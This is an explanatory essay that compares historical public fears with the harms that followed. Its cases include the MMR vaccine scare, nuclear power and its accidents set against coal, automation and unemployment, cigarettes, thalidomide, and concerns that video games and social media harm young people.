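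Some of the damage came long after the scare had faded. Vaccination had largely recovered by 2012, but many teenagers had missed the vaccine as children. In the winter and spring of 2012–13, a measles outbreak around Swansea infected about 1,200 people and killed one. A local newspaper there had campaigned against the vaccine in the late 1990s.

The United States officially eliminated measles in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew measles-elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports. The United States had recorded more than 5,400 cases since January, over twice the 2025 total, according to CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*. More than 590 people had been hospitalized. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination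 status* (2026) describes the spread as largely among the unvaccinated and the fastest in more than 30 years.

Nobody can say how many of these cases the autism scare caused. American parents also refuse vaccines for religious or political reasons, some have distrusted health officials since the Covid-19 pandemic, and others have trouble getting to a doctor. The British figures are better evidence that the fear itself did harm, because vaccination fell soon after the 1998 paper and rose again as the claim lost credibility.

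The harm from a mistaken fear depends heavily on what people give up. Someone who bought a headset after watching Reynard in 1993 lost a few dollars. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine put their own children at risk, as well as babies too young to be vaccinated, whose parents may never have believed the scare.

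## When did the public fear the wrong harm, or none?

Parents who refused the MMR vaccine to avoid an imaginary danger left their children exposed to measles, mumps and rubella. Many people who feared nuclear power made a similar mistake by preferring coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Their fear had some basis, though, since reactors did melt down.

### What people expected of nuclear power

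Many Americans turned against having a nuclear plant near them before nuclear power had caused a major accident. In 1971, 58% said they would accept one in their community (Los Angeles Times, 1994). *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* (Resources) reports that in an October 1978 Harris poll, 56% opposed a local plant and 35% favoured one. Supporters of nuclear power in general still outnumbered opponents by two to one. The Three Mile Island accident happened five months later. The public therefore showed more foresight in fearing local nuclear plants than in its fears of leaded petrol and cars, although lay people did not develop the fear of nuclear plants alone. Physicists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, had publicly questioned reactors' emergency cooling systems since 1971.

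It is less clear how bad a nuclear accident people expected. Many respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. But most data of this kind came from Oregon students and League of Women Voters members, as *Images of disaster* acknowledges. The wider public seems to have been calmer. In an October 1978 Harris poll, 64% of Americans said nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe.

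### The Rasmussen report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, was even more optimistic. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called the Rasmussen report after the professor who directed it, took 60 people three years. No commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted its fuel, so they had to calculate the risk instead of estimating it from past accidents.

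The team began with "event trees". Each starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. They then used "fault trees" to break those systems down into pumps, valves and human actions whose failure rates they could estimate. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. Multiplying the two gives a meltdown of this kind once in 100,000 years. But that is correct only if the two failures are independent. If one earthquake could cause both, a meltdown is much more likely.

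The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. The chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people soon after an accident was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so.

Critics attacked these figures, and the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In September 1978, his panel praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It found the margins of error "greatly understated", partly because Rasmussen's team could not properly allow for failures with a common cause. In its policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the Rasmussen report's summary and said it did not consider the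 overall risk figure reliable.

### Three accidents

About ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island. Engineers opened the reactor five years later and discovered that half the fuel had melted. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, says in Retro Report's *Nuclear meltdowns raised fears but growing energy needs may outweigh them* that people in charge had thought major accidents "essentially impossible". The Rasmussen report had been more realistic. According to an NRC history of the episode, it had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns.

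In three national polls, between 50% and 75% of Americans rejected the idea that the Three Mile Island accident was a freak occurrence. In the Washington area, 52% thought a "much worse" accident was at least somewhat likely. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that 81% of Canadians thought a similar accident could happen in their country. Much worse accidents followed at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Gallup found that 73% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area two months after Chernobyl, up from 45% ten years earlier.

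The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The rate calculated in the Rasmussen report implies an average of one meltdown in that time, but there have been three major accidents, in which five reactors melted down. The comparison is rough, because the report covered only American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was a much more dangerous type. Even if the calculated rate were correct, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. But Fukushima was the kind of common-cause failure that Lewis's panel had worried about. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and then a tsunami flooded its backup generators.

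The public was therefore closer to the truth than many regulators about whether serious accidents would happen.

### How many people did radiation kill?

The public was further from the truth about deaths from radiation. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, and later studies found no clear effect on health, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020). The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. At Chernobyl, Our World in Data counts 30 deaths from the explosion or from radiation sickness in the following weeks. Gale, a doctor who helped treat the victims, counts 32 in *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026).

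Chernobyl also caused thyroid cancer in children who drank contaminated milk. By 2015, doctors had diagnosed 19,233 thyroid cancers in people from the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. A United Nations committee attributed about a quarter of these to radiation. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, and Our World in Data estimates that the cancers caused by the accident will kill between 96 and 385 people.

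Experts disagree mainly about the tiny doses that reached millions of people across Europe. Radiation protection rules usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. On that assumption, if a large dose of one sievert carries a 5% chance of fatal cancer, a thousandth of a sievert carries a one in 20,000 chance. That risk is small for any one person, but if 500 million people each received such a dose, 25,000 of them would die of the resulting cancers.

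Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll depend heavily on whom researchers include. The often-quoted figure of about 4,000 deaths is for some 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die*. The Union of Concerned Scientists included people far beyond those areas and estimated 27,000 deaths (PRI, 2011). The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* cites estimates from 9,000 to 93,000. Our World in Data estimates 300 to 500, because the UN committee found no persuasive evidence of other health effects in the general population.

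Studies of cancer rates can't easily settle this. *Cancers after Chornobyl*, which covers residents of contaminated parts of Ukraine up to 2016, reports 450 thyroid cancers where 347.5 were expected, but no overall excess of solid cancers. However, the group had almost 27,000 cancers in total, so an increase of about 1% could easily have escaped notice. Baverstock and Williams (2006), in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, also warned that the focus on thyroid cancer had diverted attention from other possible effects. Estimates of deaths from bomb-test fallout rely on the same assumption about small doses, so it would be inconsistent to accept them and dismiss estimates of thousands of deaths from Chernobyl.

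If the higher estimates are right, people who expected a nuclear disaster to kill more than 10,000 were not far wrong, although the deaths would be spread over decades. Those who expected 100,000 or more were too pessimistic by any of these estimates. The Rasmussen report's worst case of 3,300 deaths covers only prompt deaths. For later cancers, the report predicts that a one-in-a-million accident would cause about 170 extra deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

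### Evacuation, cost and coal

More people died from leaving the area around Fukushima than from the radiation. Over 160,000 people left, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. By 2020 the Japanese government had attributed 2,313 deaths to the stress of evacuation and the disruption of medical care. The earthquake and tsunami make the exact number uncertain, and nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed. Public debate about reactors had focused on radiation, and hardly anyone had worried about moving frail people out of hospitals.

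Nuclear power also did serious financial harm. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. In 1983 a group of utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors that it never finished. Stricter safety rules, which public fear had encouraged, account for some of the extra cost. But even before the Three Mile Island accident, costs were rising steeply and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

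The deadliest mistake was to think that coal was safer than nuclear power. Soon after Three Mile Island, only 25% of Americans in a CBS News–New York Times poll preferred nuclear power to burning coal. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with 18.4 for oil and 2.8 for gas. A terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

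For nuclear power, Our World in Data adds 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima, and divides the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. The result is about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, and most of those deaths came from the evacuation. The same calculation with higher estimates for Chernobyl gives these rates:

| Deaths assumed from Chernobyl | Source of the estimate | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
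|---|---|---|
| 433 | Our World in Data | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | Hong Kong Observatory | 0.07 |
| 27,000 | Union of Concerned Scientists | 0.30 |
| 93,000 | Highest figure in The Ecologist | 0.98 |

Even with the highest figure, coal is 25 times as deadly as nuclear power. A coal plant that generates as much electricity as a typical large reactor, about 7 terawatt-hours a year, would kill about 170 people a year. In 20 years it would kill more people than the worst accident in the Rasmussen report would kill at once. These coal figures come from European plants with good pollution controls, and the worldwide average is probably higher.

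Utilities did not replace every cancelled reactor with coal, so nobody can say exactly how many people died because of the fear. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. In Japan, electricity became more expensive after the reactors shut down, and people heated their homes less. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power* cites a figure of 1,280 deaths from cold over the next four years.

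### Machines and mass unemployment

People have also feared for two centuries that machines would leave many workers permanently jobless. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces this worry among economists from the late eighteenth century onwards, and distinguishes it from the fears that machines would dehumanise people and that technological progress would run out. In a summary of the paper, Mokyr and Vickers describe the historical record as one of rising living standards and "largely failed predictions" of calamity.

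The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly feared that machines and cheap labour would ruin their skilled trades, rather than cause permanent mass unemployment. Many were right. Croppers, for example, finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and attacked the frames that could do it faster. In an 1817 petition, Yorkshire croppers said that 1,170 of their 3,378 members had no work and another 1,445 worked only part-time. Handloom weaving declined more slowly. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers around 1820 and about 40,000 by 1850, and their wages collapsed long before most of them left the trade.

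Total employment kept growing, and Britain's workforce rose from about 5 million in 1801 to more than 16 million in 1901. But workers' pay was slow to catch up with the growth in output. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Mokyr and colleagues accept that machines can cause unemployment and inequality in the short run, even if most people benefit eventually.

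A similar scare followed in the United States around 1960, when factories and offices began to install automatic machinery and computers. Unemployment reached 7.1% in 1961, and unions bargained for protection against automation. In 1962 President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while machines replaced workers. But employment rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 79 million in 1970, and unemployment fell to around 3.5% in 1969. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War helped, but they would not have put so many people back to work if machines had made workers unnecessary.

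Job losses were heavy in some places. The number of American soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, as mines mechanised and customers switched to oil and gas. West Virginia lost 7% of its population in the same decade. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the automation of American telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940 also hurt some workers more than others. Operators who lost their jobs were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. Young women entering the job market were about as likely to find work as before, because other jobs replaced those at the exchanges.

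The fear of permanent mass unemployment was exaggerated in both periods, but the fear of losing a particular trade often came true. National employment figures are poor evidence about the second fear, because a new job for a young typist didn't help a cropper or a miner who had lost his trade.

### Cigarettes

Cigarettes have killed many more people than nuclear power, but for decades few people worried that smoking would give them cancer. American adults smoked an average of about 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and more than 4,000 in 1963. Early opponents called cigarettes "coffin nails" and persuaded several states to ban their sale, but talked mostly about immorality and the ruin of young boys. Their movement collapsed after the First World War, during which armies supplied cigarettes to millions of soldiers.

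Widespread fear of lung cancer dates from the winter of 1953–54. Large studies had linked the disease to smoking in 1950, but most people heard little about the link until *Reader's Digest* covered it in December 1952. A year later, newspapers reported that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. Cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954. In a Gallup poll in January 1954, 41% of Americans said smoking was a cause of lung cancer. By then almost half of American adults smoked.

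The harm from smoking was hard to see because cancer usually appeared several decades later and because so many people smoked. When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned patients in London hospitals for their 1950 study, they found that 647 of 649 men with lung cancer smoked, but so did 622 of 649 men with other illnesses. The link was visible only in the small number of non-smokers, two in the cancer group and 27 in the other. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) contrast car accidents, for which good statistics are easy to find, with tobacco, whose risks researchers can assess only through complex studies.

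From 1954 the tobacco companies used advertising and paid for research to sustain doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner describe this as a deliberate strategy in some industries. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. The public's earlier moral fears about cigarettes were misdirected, and it failed to anticipate lung cancer.

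### Thalidomide

In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide over the counter, promoting it as an unusually safe sedative. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies. Many had very short or missing limbs, and about 40% of all the affected babies died around the time of birth.

The public began to fear thalidomide only when its link to birth defects became known. On 26 November 1961 a German newspaper reported that the paediatrician Widukind Lenz suspected the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it almost immediately. Americans became alarmed in July 1962, when *The Washington Post* described how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. She had wanted better evidence of safety, especially after a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients.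 Her caution prevented most of the harm in the United States before the public knew of the danger.

Several things hid the danger elsewhere. Grünenthal had not tested the drug on pregnant animals, and many doctors thought the placenta would protect a foetus. Thalidomide caused these defects only if a woman took it during about two weeks early in pregnancy, often before she knew she was pregnant. Her baby was born months later, and each hospital saw only a few cases. West Germany had no national register of birth defects that could have revealed the pattern. In 1958 a Bavarian paediatrician had also publicly blamed fallout from bomb tests for malformed babies, which gave people another explanation.

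Thalidomide was new, and its effects were delayed and poorly understood, so it had several of the qualities that make up unknown risk. These qualities did not frighten people who thought they were taking a harmless sleeping pill, because people can dread a hazard only after they recognise it.

### Social amplification and attenuation

Some hazards attract little fear even after scientists recognise them, while some small accidents cause great alarm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed that the level of concern depends on what happens to information about a hazard as it spreads through society. They call the strengthening of public concern amplification and its weakening attenuation, by analogy with a signal amplifier.

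The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a scientific report. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each select part of what they hear about it, interpret it in light of their own values, and pass on a changed version. Concern tends to grow if coverage is heavy, experts disagree, the story is dramatic, or it reminds people of something frightening. The news from Three Mile Island was dramatic, with reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days, and nuclear power already reminded people of mushroom clouds.

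People then decide how to respond by using mental shortcuts, listening to groups they belong to, and considering whether the event suggests that worse is coming. They may also start to avoid a place or product that has gained a bad reputation. These responses have consequences, such as lower sales or stricter regulation, and other people react to those in turn. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. French producers had at first expected to benefit from the recall.

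Public reactions can change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues say that shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

Attenuation can happen at any of the same steps. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, among the serious hazards that aroused little interest. Smokers died one at a time, so reporters had no single event to cover, and advertisements associated cigarettes with pleasure.

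Information can also be lost before it reaches journalists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to kill pests in soil and grain. People were worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those. It knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but the public heard much less about these emissions.

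Critics object that "amplification" makes sense only if there is an original level of risk to compare with the public's reaction. Kasperson and colleagues deny that society distorts a "true" risk, but they set out to explain why people react strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which in practice makes expert opinion the standard. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, worried in 1988 that the approach would direct attention to supposedly exaggerated fears. If the experts are wrong, as some regulators were about meltdowns, a strong public reaction may correct their mistake.

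Comparing a fear with the harm that later occurred avoids this problem, but it can't show whether people are overreacting to a hazard now. The framework is also hard to prove wrong, and it is more useful for explaining a reaction after the fact than for predicting which hazards people will fear. If heavy news coverage frightens people, that counts as amplification, and if it doesn't, something else must have attenuated the signal. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have a full theory and that its power to predict public reactions was still untested.

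## Were people right to fear that new media would harm the young?

Adults have worried about almost every new medium that children enjoyed, including novels, radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. They usually feared that the young would become addicted, copy the worst of what they saw, or give up something better. Researchers find these harms much harder to count than deaths from coal smoke or measles, and several of the disputes are unresolved.

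### From novels to social media

Eighteenth-century critics complained that a "reading mania" was making young people reckless and immoral. After Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* appeared in 1774, people said that readers were killing themselves in imitation of its hero, and Leipzig banned the book. Most of the surviving complaints come from clergymen, doctors and reviewers, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary parents thought.

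There is better evidence for radio. Americans owned 1.5 million radio sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, according to the psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America warned of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared them to alcoholics.

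In 1954 Gallup found that about 70% of American adults at least partly blamed crime comics and crime programmes on radio and television for juvenile delinquency. Some towns had already held public burnings of comics. Also in 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a bestselling book against comics, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a code that removed most crime and horror. Delinquency kept rising in the 1960s without the crime comics, so they can hardly have been a main cause. The historian Carol Tilley later went through Wertham's notes and found that he had altered and combined children's statements.

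Worry about television lasted longer. In a 1993 Times Mirror poll, about 80% of Americans said that violence in television entertainment harmed society. Many people soon thought the same of video games, and in a 2013 Harris poll, 58% of Americans saw a link between violent games and violent behaviour in teenagers. In a 2024 survey, 72% of British adults supported banning children under 16 from having social media accounts, according to *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*.

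### Why research keeps starting again

Orben argues that these episodes follow a cycle of four stages. First, a medium becomes popular, and people blame it for a trend that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression. Second, politicians take up the cause, because it lets them defend children without tackling harder problems such as poverty, and they ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no shared theory for applying what was learned from the last medium. Fourth, before they finish, public attention and research money move to a newer medium.

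Researchers waste the most time in the third stage. They begin by asking whether the whole medium harms all children, which is too broad to answer usefully, and take some years to ask which content affects which children. Researchers studying films had reached the narrower question by 1933, and those studying radio by 1941. In 1951 one researcher complained that "we seem to go through the same stages". Yet early research on smartphones again compared total screen time with the average teenager's mood.

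If Orben is right, we can tell little about whether a scare was justified from the fact that it ended. Parents stopped worrying about radio when television arrived, though no one had shown that radio was harmless. Public concern about leaded petrol also faded while the danger was still growing.

Orben calls the episodes "panics", but she does not claim that new media are safe. She expects a seriously harmful technology to appear sooner or later, and fears that scientists will take too long to recognise the harm. By then people may depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore suggests that governments act on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct their mistakes. In a later statement published by the University of Cambridge, she said that current scientific methods "simply cannot deal with the pace of digital technology development".

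She chose her cases because they looked alike, which weakens her account. Other media, such as podcasts, spread with little alarm about children. Without a list of every new medium, including the ones that frightened nobody, it's hard to know how regular the cycle is.

### Do violent video games make children violent?

Psychologists have studied this question for decades and mostly disagree about how to interpret small effects. In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies covering about 130,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour, which would account for nearly 4% of the variation in aggression. But many of the experiments measured aggression by how loud a noise players blasted at an opponent, or how much hot sauce they served to someone who disliked it. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in 2017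 and concluded that journals had published too many positive results, and that the true short-term effect was probably much smaller.

Studies that follow children over time are more relevant to the fear. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 of them. Children who played violent games later became slightly more physically aggressive, with a standardised effect of 0.08 after the researchers allowed for other differences between the children. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 such studies and found an effect of 0.06. Despite the similar results, Prescott's team treated theirs as evidence of a real effect, while Drummond's team argued that anything below 0.1 could easily come from flaws in the studies.

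Preregistration limits one of those flaws. Researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so they can't try several analyses and report only the most striking one. In a preregistered study in 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein asked 1,004 British teenagers which games they played, used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked the teenagers' carers about aggressive behaviour. They found no link between playing violent games and aggression. The same year, Simone Kühn and colleagues published an experiment in which adults played the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* regularly for two months. The players became no more aggressive than people who had played a peaceful game or none.

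Arrests of young Americans for violent crimes also fell by nearly four-fifths between 1994 and 2020, while violent games became mass entertainment, which is evidence against the theory. Many other things changed over those years, including children's exposure to lead, so the trend can't rule out a small effect. But if games caused a large rise in violence, other changes must have more than offset it.

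Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, also objects that the argument for restricting games assumes all children react to them the same way. Thierer opposes most regulation of the internet, but research on individual differences supports him on this point. That research also allows for the possibility that games harm a few vulnerable children, which would not be visible in an average.

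California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005. The Supreme Court struck the law down on free-speech grounds in 2011, by seven votes to two (Magid, 2024, *They Built What?!*). The majority noted that the researcher whose work California relied on had acknowledged that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects.

The fear that video games would turn large numbers of children into violent criminals was overblown. It is still unclear whether they make some children slightly more likely to shout or shove. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said there was a small, reliable link between video games and such behaviour, but too little evidence to conclude that they cause violence.

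### Social media and teenage depression

The case against social media began with a decline in teenagers' mental health. In an official survey, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2011 to about 20% in 2021. Smartphones spread over the same decade. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that phones and social media had caused much of the increase by reducing children's sleep, attention and time with friends.

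Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, replies that graphs like these often show only a few convenient years, and that such trends rise and fall without a known cause. The American figure had dropped to about 15% by 2024, even though teenagers were still using their phones. Changes to the survey during the pandemic make the exact size of the rise and fall uncertain.

Correlations between individual teenagers' use of digital technology and their mood are mostly weak. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* cites a 2019 analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained only 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes. That is a correlation of about 0.06. But the analysis covered more than social media, and it averaged boys with girls and light users with heavy ones. Haidt's *Why Some Researchers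 Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* reports that girls who spend more than four hours a day on social media are two to three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spend an hour or less.

Depressed girls may also spend more time online because they are depressed. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks this explains much of the link. Researchers can partly test this by measuring the same children repeatedly. A University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found that those who used social media more did not have worse symptoms a year later. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a reply by Haidt's colleagues at After Babel, argues that studies should test the specific claim in his book, which concerns heavy use, adolescents, and disorders such as anxiety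 and depression.

The relationship between social media use and wellbeing may also not be linear. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day have the highest wellbeing, above those who never use it. Light use might improve wellbeing, or teenagers who are already cheerful and sociable might tend to be light users.

Experiments avoid the problem of whether social media use or depression came first. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials in which researchers randomly assigned some of 1,491 people to cut down on social media or stop using it. Their depression symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41) relative to those who carried on. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person who cut down or stopped ended up with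 milder symptoms than about 60% of those who carried on. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do.

These trials may also miss some of the harm. Someone who leaves social media for three weeks while all their friends stay on it may feel left out, which would not happen if everyone left. *Why Small Experimental Effects of Social Media Use Are Compatible* argues that the trials provide little evidence against Haidt's theory because they measure a different effect from the one in dispute. This is a reasonable point, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any trial that failed to support the theory.

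Natural experiments come closer to measuring what happens when a whole community starts using social media. Between 2004 and 2006 Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, for reasons that had little to do with students' mental health. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges before and after Facebook arrived, and reported in 2022 that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the best evidence of harm, although it concerns college students and a much simpler Facebook than today's. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski studied Facebook's spread in 72 countries and found no evidence that it had harmed wellbeing.

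Critics objected that the averages in Vuorre and Przybylski's papers hid harm to particular groups, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had helped design one study. In a tone typical of the dispute, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that their critics' commentary lacked "elements of genuine scientific inquiry".

### Two questions that sound alike

People disagree partly about which question to ask. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch now separate the "product safety question", whether ordinary use of social media is safe for a child, from the "historical trends question", whether social media caused the rise in mental illness in the early 2010s.

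Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, say the answer to the first question is clearly no. They cite surveys, company documents, correlational studies, experiments and natural experiments. Some of the harm they describe is direct, and much easier to attribute to social media than depression is. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government, which found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and that about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. Grooming is harmful whether or not it correlates with other problems, but these figures don't show how much of it would have happened elsewhere.

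Odgers mostly disputes the historical claim. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book, she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and found "no, small and mixed associations". She could be right about this even if social media is unsafe for many children.

Official bodies are similarly divided. In 2023 the US Surgeon General said that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children, while the National Academies found that the research did not support the claim that it had changed adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, because the Surgeon General wanted proof of safety and the Academies wanted proof of harm. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, likewise report that scientific organisations have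 reached different conclusions and made different recommendations.

### Courts and age limits in 2026

Courts and governments acted while researchers still disagreed. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube (Politics and Rights Review, *Social Media Ban*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 American states that it had deliberately made its platforms addictive to children. It also agreed to set daily time limits for children and to stop sending them notifications during school hours (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

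A jury can decide whether a company behaved carelessly without explaining a national trend in depression. The settlement ended the states' trial before the jury reached a verdict. But the lawsuits did bring out evidence that academic researchers rarely see, such as a former Meta engineering director's testimony that the company had put profit before safety.

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media platforms to keep out children under 16. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed limits, and five had them in force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments favor safer-design rules more often than full bans.

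Australia's social media ban for under-16s has so far been a poor test of whether social media harms children, because most children kept using it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, but the share using a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. A separate study of 408 adolescents also found little change in how often they used social media, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years and says it is too early to judge the effects on wellbeing.

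Many children have suffered the direct harms that parents fear, such as grooming and bullying. The larger fear is that social media caused an epidemic of teenage mental illness, and whether it did is unresolved.

### Why more studies may not settle it

When nearly every teenager uses social media, researchers have few non-users to compare them with, and those few are unusual. Some have strict parents or few friends to message. Doctors had similar trouble detecting the harm from smoking when almost all their male patients smoked. Harm from social media may be even harder to detect, because it can affect teenagers who have never opened an account but whose friends no longer go out.

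An effect that is small on average can also matter a great deal. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes an argument by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people. If 10% of teenagers have symptoms severe enough to count as depression, and everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.09 standard deviations, the share with depression would rise to about 11.7%, assuming symptoms follow a bell curve. That would be 170,000 extra cases among ten million teenagers. But the average doesn't show whether everyone gets slightly worse or 9% of teenagers get worse by a full standard deviation while the rest stay the same.

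This argument doesn't show that the effect is real. A survey can easily be off by 0.09 standard deviations, and a bias that small could produce 170,000 imaginary cases.

For some harms, researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Attention might mean a score on a laboratory test, the time before someone switches apps, or whether they can finish a novel. A person could decline on one of these measures but not the others. Haidt publicised a 2026 study that linked a sharp increase in children's use of social media to weaker verbal and spatial memory. City Journal's *Social Media Hurts Kids’ Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026) describes how a critic challenged the results almost at once.

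### Did people simply stop minding?

In "The Doomers Were Right" (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger algon33 argues that critics of books and television correctly foresaw what would be lost. In his view, their fears look foolish now only because later generations don't value the same things. Other people often list the same fears to show that such worries are silly. To test his argument, it helps to separate what the critics predicted from how people felt about it afterwards.

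| Prediction | What happened | How most people see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing will weaken memory | Fewer people learn long works by heart | A small price for books |
| Coffee houses will destroy the social order | Customers discussed politics and sometimes plotted, but society did not collapse | They approve of many of the political changes |
| Television will destroy the ability to read | Test scores held steady for decades | They still value reading |

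The prediction about writing comes from Plato, whose Socrates warns that learners will stop using their memories. It has some support. In the 1930s the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded Yugoslav singers who could perform epics thousands of lines long without a text. Lord concluded that singers tended to lose this skill once they learned to rely on written versions. But people lost the habit of memorising more than the ability, since literate people can still memorise enormous texts when they have a reason to. Many Muslims, for example, know the whole Quran by heart.

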